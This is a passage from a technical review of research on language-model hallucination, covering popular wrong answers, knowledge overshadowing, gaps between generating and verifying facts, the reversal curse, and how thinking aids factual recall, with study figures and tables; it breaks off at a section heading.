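In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high likelihood under the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. They tested an initial set on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

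An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were usually less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model said you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said you can't see anything in the mirror. Some of the smaller models' advantage came from uninformative answers like this one. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't score well by being vague.

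Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording in the questions had confused GPT-3. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. GPT-Neo/J also got worse with size, although the researchers had not used it to choose the questions. These checks make imitation a good explanation for many of the errors, but the researchers did not count how often each falsehood appears in the training text.

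TruthfulQA also provides little evidence about how models rate answers. Even the multiple-choice version measures the share of the total likelihood that a model assigns to the true answers, so it tests generation scores. A model that assigned a high likelihood to the superstition about mirrors might still have labelled it false.

### Errors in generating and errors in classifying

Models would make errors even if every training text were correct, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved by linking generation to a classification test. Half of the test's examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from all plausible errors. The simplest version of their result is

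err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is its error rate on the test (called Is-It-Valid), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures miscalibration. The test uses the model as a classifier by calling a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|.

A numerical example shows why the inequality holds. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of the possible errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of more than 0.1. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution. If δ is zero, the model, like the training distribution, gives all rejected texts a total probability of 0.3. But each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. When errors far outnumber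 valid texts, that is close to zero, and nearly all of the 0.3 must come from other errors. The model therefore generates errors at least about 40% of the time, which is twice the classifier's average error rate of 20%.

The result applies most clearly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. In this argument, the errors come from missing information, and the wrong date need not be a common one. They attribute the copying of popular falsehoods to "garbage in, garbage out" and do not analyze it formally, though they add that later training reduces some common misconceptions.

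The classifier in this proof labels each text by whether its generation score is above a cut-off. The inequality doesn't involve the model's prompted or internal ratings, and it would still hold if a probe on the same model could classify every text perfectly. So it doesn't show that a model judges answers better than it generates them, even though Kalai and colleagues describe generating as harder than classifying.

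They also argue that models keep guessing after further training because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". This could explain why a model names a manufacturer when it has little evidence for any, but not why it names one manufacturer when it rates another as more likely to be correct.

### How popular are the wrong answers?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined whether an answer's frequency in training affects which wrong answers models give. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They had no access to the training data, so they used two Wikipedia counts instead. An answer's popularity was the number of language editions with a page about it, and its co-occurrence was the number of articles that mention it together with the subject of the question.

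For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, depending on the dataset, and 20% to 40% co-occurred more often with the subject. The medians are less consistent:

| ChatGPT's wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the model's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
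| Co-occurrence of the model's answer | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Co-occurrence of the correct answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |

On the film questions, ChatGPT's wrong answers had a median popularity of 5, against 21 for the correct answers. ChatGPT got 94% of these questions right, so its few errors may come from unusually obscure films. The researchers also recorded a popularity of zero for names they could not find, which may have lowered the median for wrong answers. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that famous directors crowd out the right one.

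The percentages should also be compared with a baseline of about 50%, because a wrong answer picked at random from the correct answers to other questions would be more popular than the truth about half the time. In the other five models, the share was close to that on films and songs, at 44% to 64%. It was 69% to 79% on basketball, where the models tended to name large cities. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct, so it repeated the same cities many times. But a large city is also a sensible guess for anyone who doesn't know where a player was born. Frequency can crowd out a correct answer only if the model has some knowledge of that answer, and the other five models were right only 4% to 13% of the time on basketball.

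Co-occurrence has a much lower baseline, because a randomly chosen director will hardly ever appear in more articles with a film than its actual director does. In these five models, 5% to 16% of wrong answers about films and songs co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did, compared with 33% to 47% of wrong answers about basketball. Association with the subject may therefore explain some errors, but it can't explain most of the errors on films and songs.

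Ni and colleagues also found that ChatGPT gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that co-occurred more often with the subject. After they controlled for the popularity of the answer and the subject, the rank correlation was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs. It was only 0.04 on basketball, where the wrong answers were most biased towards popular ones. The researchers stress that their findings are correlational.

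Co-occurrence is usually a sign that an answer is right. On balanced sets of right and wrong answers, a cut-off on co-occurrence correctly classified 88% of film answers and 87% of song answers, compared with 82% and 81% for a cut-off on the model's probability. A model that relied more on co-occurrence might make fewer errors overall, while still failing when the strongest association is misleading.

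The popularity of the question's subject seems to matter less. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied facts that Llama 2 7B gave correctly for one wording of a question but not for another. They sorted about 200 of the errors into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. Wrong names were about equally common at every level of popularity, from subjects with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views in a year to those with more than a million. They also found only a weak link between less popular facts and more frequent errors. These findings suggest that obscurity alone doesn't determine how a model fails on a fact it has learned. They don't contradict the results on wrong answers, because a model can still answer a question about an obscure film with the name of a famous director.

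### Experiments that control the frequencies

Researchers can separate frequency from other causes by choosing the training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem in another.

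To measure the models' preference, Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. With consistent errors, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when all the solutions had the same length. The model therefore had a small preference for correct solutions over random errors, but none over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. The exception was one differently constructed rule, for which it scored 55.6%.

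The more common test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, and the model gave the correct one the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs with random errors. Most of this apparent preference arises because the probability of a wrong solution is split among many different ones. If the correct solution has a probability of 0.5 and ten wrong ones have 0.05 each, the correct one wins every comparison, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable. Splitting helps the correct solution here because the errors differ from one another, whereas it hurt the correct answer in the heart-attack example, where that answer had several names.

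Common errors are therefore more likely to crowd out correct answers when they agree with one another. When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. Krestnikov had earlier argued that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew the claim after two experiments failed to support it under the stricter measure. These results come from formal maths and models of up to about three billion parameters.

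*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where all the training statements were true but some facts appeared more often than others. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model may name Kim Jong Un, a politician, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". Zhang, Li and colleagues call this overshadowing. In a simpler example, "Happy New Year" appears many times in training and "Happy Groundhog Day" only a few. If a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common statement has overshadowed the rare one.

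Their error measure, R, is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it belongs. They related R to three variables:

- P, relative popularity, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- L, relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, of which only "singer" sets it apart, so L is 7.
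- S is the size of the model.

In each case R rises with the logarithm of the variable. For popularity, the formula is

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Raising P from 2 to 10 thus adds as much to R as raising it from 10 to 50. The formulas for L and S have the same form with their own constants.

To test the law, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, changing one variable at a time. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They then trained existing models further on invented facts in ordinary language and used the fitted lines to predict those models' error rates. The average relative error of the predictions was 8.0%, equivalent to predicting a rate of 54% when the true rate is 50%. The law can hold only over a limited range, because at a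 high enough P it would predict that models give the common answer more often after the wrong prompt than after the right one.

Because the researchers set the frequencies, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia counts. It also suggests that larger models can be more prone to this kind of error, as they were on TruthfulQA. But the experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether a model that completed "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" would have rated "Day" higher, or whether it had learned the rare statement.

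### When the model knows the facts that decide the question

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models had the knowledge they failed to use. Their explanation is a model of inference with two hidden steps. A prompt activates a "key", which is a salient cue, and the key retrieves a "task", which is a relation or pattern learned with it. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is a sum over all combinations of key k and task t:

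P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

In their example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. "50 metres" suggests walking, but "car wash" is the cue that matters, because the car has to get there. If the distance cue is much more common in training, the model may answer "walk".

Their theorem gives the conditions under which the shortcut wins. Let π be the frequency of a key–task pair in training, with the subscript s for the shortcut and an asterisk for the correct path. Then, approximately,

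P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)]

The second ratio is at least 1 by assumption, so the shortcut answer is more probable whenever its path was more common in training.

The theorem also assumes that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two paths. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds after reading a prompt are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If the shortcut was nine times as common in training, but the prompt fits the correct path twenty times as well, the odds favor the correct path by 20 to 9. The theorem fixes the strength of the evidence at 1, so even a sentence in the prompt that should decide the question has no effect on the odds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a special case. In a more general version, the prompt can shift the odds by a limited amount, but a large enough imbalance in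 training still outweighs it. Neither version explains why a clear statement in the prompt would have so little effect.

The researchers paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. Gemini wrote a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out, and the tested model had to choose between the two names. In the paper's example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description ends by stating that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

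Each question came with two check questions, asked separately, about whether the deciding fact applied to each scientist. "Low" and "high" in the table refer to how much reasoning the model did before answering.

| Model | Errors | Both checks right | Errors when both checks were right | Share of errors with both checks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
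| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

In most settings, about half or more of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both check questions correctly. The last column is highest for Gemini mainly because it answered nearly all the check questions correctly. Gemini also helped write the questions, which makes it hard to compare with the others. DeepSeek without reasoning is a clearer case. It erred 34.5% of the time when it got both checks right and 41.3% when it did not, so having the facts available helped only a little. Reasoning cut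 DeepSeek's and Claude's errors by about three quarters, which suggests that they could use the facts if they first wrote them out.

This is close to a generator–validator gap in recent commercial models, although the check questions concern the deciding fact rather than the whole answer. The evidence that frequency caused it is much weaker. The researchers had no access to the training data. They scored each scientist's fame from Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. Claude on the low setting made errors 17.4% of the time in those cases and 34.2% of the time in the others, and the difference went in the same direction in all eight settings. A model probably knows more about famous people, which makes them easier to rule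 out. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a specific association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, rather than a general preference for famous names. That is plausible, but they did not measure how common those associations were.

They also tried 500 everyday problems like the one about the car wash, where the prompt contains the deciding information. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the model has to choose between towing the trailer there and walking over without it. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Missing facts about the world can't easily explain these errors, but the experiment didn't test whether the models would have rated their own choices as wrong.

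### Does frequency affect answers more than ratings?

Frequency creates a gap only if it moves generation more than it moves the rating. Suppose a model's knowledge of a fact favours the correct answer over a popular wrong one by an amount e, measured in log-odds. Popularity favours the wrong answer by g in generation and by r in the rating. The wrong answer wins in generation if g is greater than e, and the correct answer wins in the rating if r is less than e. A gap of this kind therefore requires

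r < e < g

When e is 2 and g is 3, there is a gap if r is 1. If r is 3, the model writes the wrong answer and then rates it correct, which is a consistent error. Popularity explains both outcomes equally well, so a high rate of popular wrong answers is not evidence of a gap.

On the Volvo B58 question, Gemma's generation scores favour "BMW" over "Volvo" by 4.1 in log-odds, its prompted ratings favour "BMW" by only 0.2, and the probe favours "Volvo" by 1.3. The three scales aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this change of sign if frequency acts mainly on generation. Other explanations of the gap also predict it, and Gekhman and colleagues did not count how often "B58" appears near "BMW" in Gemma's training data.

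An experiment on learning new facts suggests how the answer a model generates could differ from the one it recognizes as correct. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained Llama 3 and Gemma on invented facts about countries, cities and animals. One set of texts stated each fact plainly in ten different ways, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." Another set conveyed it indirectly. A text might list several cities with a colour for each and then give only the colour of the country's capital, so the right city appeared with the country no more often than the others.

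Models trained on the plain statements answered direct questions perfectly but scored only 43% to 58% when they had to pick the same answer from a list. They also gave the city about the same probability after "is not" as after "is", so they had learned which words appear together but not how the sentence relates them. Models trained on the indirect texts scored at least 95% on direct questions and 99% on the lists.

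Zhang and colleagues then undid the training in some layers at a time. After training on plain statements, direct answers depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while choosing from a list depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect texts, both depended on the lowest third. Frequency could therefore raise an answer's generation score without raising its rating equally. If "Toronto" often appears near "Canada", the middle layers might favour it as the capital while the lower layers still support "Ottawa". But the experiment did not include such misleading associations, and it found the opposite gap in the cases it tested, where models produced correct answers that they failed to choose from a list.

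Models' yes-or-no judgements partly follow word frequency, as their generated answers do. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer is more often "yes" when the second sentence has the more common verb, because general verbs tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, someone who whispers also talks, but someone who talks may not be whispering. On examples that break this pattern, the AUC of four models was 8 to 14 points lower than on examples that follow it. Further training on this kind of task widened the difference to between 16 and 25 points.

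Internal ratings seem to be affected too, though perhaps less. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, probes kept some ability to detect errors caused by an association with the subject, while the answer's probability was no help in detecting them. On the scientist questions, Hu and colleagues found that three detectors based on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.66, slightly better than the 0.53 to 0.58 of detectors based on the model's uncertainty.

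These differences are in the expected direction, but they show how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, not how much frequency changes each score. To measure that, researchers would have to set the frequencies in training, as the overshadowing experiments did, and then record the generation score, the prompted rating and the internal rating of the same answers. If more exposure to a misleading association raised all three scores equally for the wrong answer, frequency would explain the error but not why the scores disagree.

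## Why can a model recognise a fact that it cannot produce?

A model can fail to generate a correct answer that it has learned too weakly, even when there is no popular wrong answer. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall a name that they would recognise in a list, and psychologists treat recall and recognition as partly separate abilities. In language models, much of the difference may come from how many wrong answers the right one has to outrank.

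### One competitor or a thousand

Suppose a question has 1,000 plausible answers and a model scores each one. The scores of the 999 wrong answers form a bell curve, and the correct answer's score lies some number of standard deviations above their average.

| Lead of the correct answer | Beats one random wrong answer | Beats three | Beats all 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 97.7% | 93.3% | ≈ 0% |
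| 3 standard deviations | 99.9% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 4 standard deviations | > 99.9% | > 99.9% | 97% |

With a lead of 2, the model would do well on a multiple-choice test with four options but almost never write the correct answer. A yes-or-no judgement is also easier than writing the answer, because the model only has to put one score on the right side of a threshold. As the fact appears more often in training and the lead grows to 4, the difference between recognising the answer and writing it nearly disappears.

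This explains how a model can judge more accurately than it answers, but not how its answers and ratings can conflict. In the example, the same scores decide both tests, so if the model generates a wrong answer, it also rates that answer above the correct one. K wouldn't show a gap either, because it compares answers in pairs for both kinds of score. A conflict arises only if the model uses different information to generate and to judge, or weighs it differently.

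### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked how well models could produce and recognise facts as they learned them. They invented 150 facts, which therefore could not have been in the models' earlier training, on subjects such as medicine and politics. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences for each fact, none of them questions, and trained Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 on them, using a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) of each. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. To offset any tendency to say yes, they asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

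Verification improved before generation in all eight models. At some stages of training, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was near zero. More training usually closed the gap, and did so faster in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end. The training loss did not reflect the gap and could fall steadily while it appeared and closed.

In the next phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. Verification stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model that has only partly learned a fact, or has partly forgotten it, can therefore recognise the fact without being able to produce it.

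The false statements in this experiment were fairly easy to reject. The paper's appendix describes statements that pair an invented answer with a real subject, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject these, and accept the true statements, by recognising that two strange names belong together. Pairing Blue Striped Axzazari with a different invented drug would have been a harder test, but Davidson and colleagues avoided such statements because they would not be definitely false.

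*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern for real facts. After a model trained on a specialised subject, its exact-match score on trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. But those tests covered different facts from the trivia questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the model still recognised the answers it could no longer produce.

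### When the answer changes

In a third phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked an open question. But when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

Training on the new answer makes the model less likely to generate the old one, but it doesn't necessarily change the model's judgement of the old one, because the new training text contains no statement that the old answer is false. In this phase, the model generates answers more accurately than it judges them, so if it still accepts an answer it no longer generates, its judgement may be out of date.

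Commercial models show signs of the same problem. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American singles chart, in a particular week. The models rejected random songs from the top ten more often than songs that had held that position a week earlier or later.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

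Because the training data of commercial models is secret, Davidson and colleagues compared subjects that attract different amounts of coverage. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. To make the false statements, they changed the index value by up to 2%, the scores by up to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers.

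For the oldest and least covered events, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but not reliably produce it, and with still more they could do both. The models reached this last stage earliest for share prices, later for basketball, and never fully for the lottery. The three stages came in the same order as with the invented facts, although the researchers inferred coverage from the subject and the year instead of counting texts.

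The table below averages results across the three subjects, with reasoning set to low. The last column rescales judging accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100, as Mancoridis and Hitzig did for consistency.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | True statements accepted (%) | False statements rejected (%) | Judging accuracy (%) | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
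| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 34 |

Davidson and colleagues report the raw gap between judging and answering, which is 28 points for GPT 5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in every model except nano, the adjusted judging score is within four points of the share of correct answers. We would expect this if the models correctly judged the facts they could produce and guessed about the rest. The raw gap is largest for nano, at 39 points, even though nano produced no correct answers and judged worse than chance. These averages are therefore poor evidence that the models recognise facts they can't produce.

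Results for particular periods are more convincing. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. If it judged those games correctly and guessed on the rest, its judgements would be 75% accurate. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. The experiment with invented facts provides stronger evidence still, because verification was well above chance when generation was near zero.

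### How exposure changes what a model stores

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, using 25 relations such as the largest city in a country. For each relation, they looked for one linear formula that turns the hidden state for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into the state for the answer, such as "trumpet". They tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's state and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended.

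This worked better for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together more often in training (the correlation with the average count was 0.82). It worked more than 90% of the time once the average passed roughly 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether the average reached that level early or late in training.

These figures are averages for whole relations, so they don't measure how often a single fact must appear in training. A model may also store facts in a form that no linear formula captures. But the results suggest that exposure affects how a model stores facts as well as how often it answers correctly, and that larger models may need less exposure.

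### Encoded but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines how many factual errors involve facts that a model has stored but fails to produce. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected eight replies per question from 13 models.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether the model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist". In one task the model had to continue the passage, and in the other it had to name the bassist when asked after the same passage. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were correct.

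To test recall, the researchers asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions asked for the band. To pass, a model had to answer each question correctly more than half the time. The researchers tested recall with and without thinking, which is text the model writes before its answer, but tested encoding only without thinking.

| Model | Encoded (%) | Recalled directly (%) | Recalled only with thinking (%) | Encoded but not recalled (%) |
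|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. The largest Gemma model left far fewer facts unencoded than the smallest, but it had encoded more facts that it couldn't recall.

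The definitions create part of this difference. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as recalling it only if it passes all four recall tests. If it passed each test with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would appear to encode 99% of facts and recall 66%, even though every test was equally hard. The real effect is smaller because a model's results on questions about the same fact are not independent, but it still makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

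The passages also contain clues. The one about the band Love and Money gives its city, the year it formed and the names of three members. Calderon and colleagues removed answers that seemed easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B's low encoding score shows that a weak model can rarely infer the answer from the passage. A stronger model might infer more from the same clues. It might also have memorised the passage as a string of words, which meets the researchers' definition of encoding, but most people would expect more than that from someone who knows a fact.

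Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. They conclude that models miss rare facts mainly because they fail to recall them.

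That is true of most of the model's failures on rare facts, but the comparison in percentage points understates how much rarity affects encoding, because both encoding scores are close to 100%. The model failed to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, an elevenfold difference, while failures to recall were only 2.4 times as common among rare facts. Even the rare facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so facts from more obscure sources may be missing from the model more often.

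### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and Calderon and colleagues interpret it as a failure of recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. With four answer options to choose from, reverse questions were easier than original-direction ones for nine of the thirteen models tested and about equally hard for the other four.

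The reversal curse results from how models learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from text containing A. A reverse question requires predicting A from text containing B, which that training never directly reinforces. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in only one direction leaves the correct reverse answer with the same score as every wrong one.

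Models can pick a reversed fact from a list, which may seem odd if they give it no higher probability than a wrong answer. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They trained six models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the researchers then gave the description and asked for the name, the models' answers scored at most 4% for overlap with the correct one. Given four names to choose from, the models were right 65% to 78% of the time.

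Given a list of names, a model can recall the description it learned for each one and compare it with the question. It can therefore choose the right name without having stored the reverse fact, from description to name.

Lin and colleagues' other result supports this explanation. They also trained the models on sentences that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne." The models then scored 85% to 94% on open questions that asked for the name. But when they had to choose the name from four options, they scored 22% to 31%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models mostly wrote facts that began with a name, which doesn't help if the model has learned only to go from the description to the name.

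In Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment on invented facts, some models could answer a question but not pick the same answer from a list. Recognition is therefore not always easier than production. Which is easier depends on whether the test provides a cue that the model has learned to use.

A model can also answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating options. One of Calderon and colleagues' reverse questions is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four options. A reader who had never heard of Paterson could rule that option out. A correct answer to such a question therefore doesn't show that the model knows the reverse fact but fails to produce it.

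*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the curse is purely a failure of recall. Models trained to fill in hidden words, a method that can reduce the curse, answered reverse questions only when their training had explicitly made them predict the original subject. Even then, their hidden states suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries. A model trained in one direction may therefore lack the reverse entry. The gap for Wikipedia facts is probably smaller than in Lin and colleagues' experiment because real texts often state a fact in both directions.

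### Why thinking recovers some facts

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues counted as encoded but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Thinking helped more where direct recall was weaker. For Gemini 3 Pro, the benefit was about 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

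Thinking increased the share of questions that these models answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers would make at least one correct answer more likely, but could not alone explain this increase. The models might also have inferred answers they had not stored. The low recovery rate for unencoded facts is evidence against this, but not conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

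In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two ways thinking could help a model find a stored fact. They worked mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lets users turn thinking on or off, and with two sets of 1,000 mostly simple questions.

The extra text may let the network do more computation before it answers. Each added token passes through all the layers and leaves hidden states that later tokens can use. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit doesn't come merely from switching the model into its thinking mode. Adding more filler stopped helping after a certain point, about 2,000 tokens on one set, and filler never matched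 real thinking.

The other possibility is that related facts help the model recall the answer, which the researchers call factual priming. They extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini without thinking named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text of the same length.

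Priming resembles Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding, except that the model writes its own context. False facts in that context can also lead to wrong answers. On the second set of questions, 71% of final answers were correct when all the checkable facts in the thinking were true, but 32% were correct when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the final answer. A smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

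Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not help GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 produce facts, but they compared low effort with medium effort and never turned reasoning off. The two findings are compatible if a little reasoning provides most of the benefit. The kind of reasoning may matter too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can teach them to.

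### Improving recall without teaching the fact

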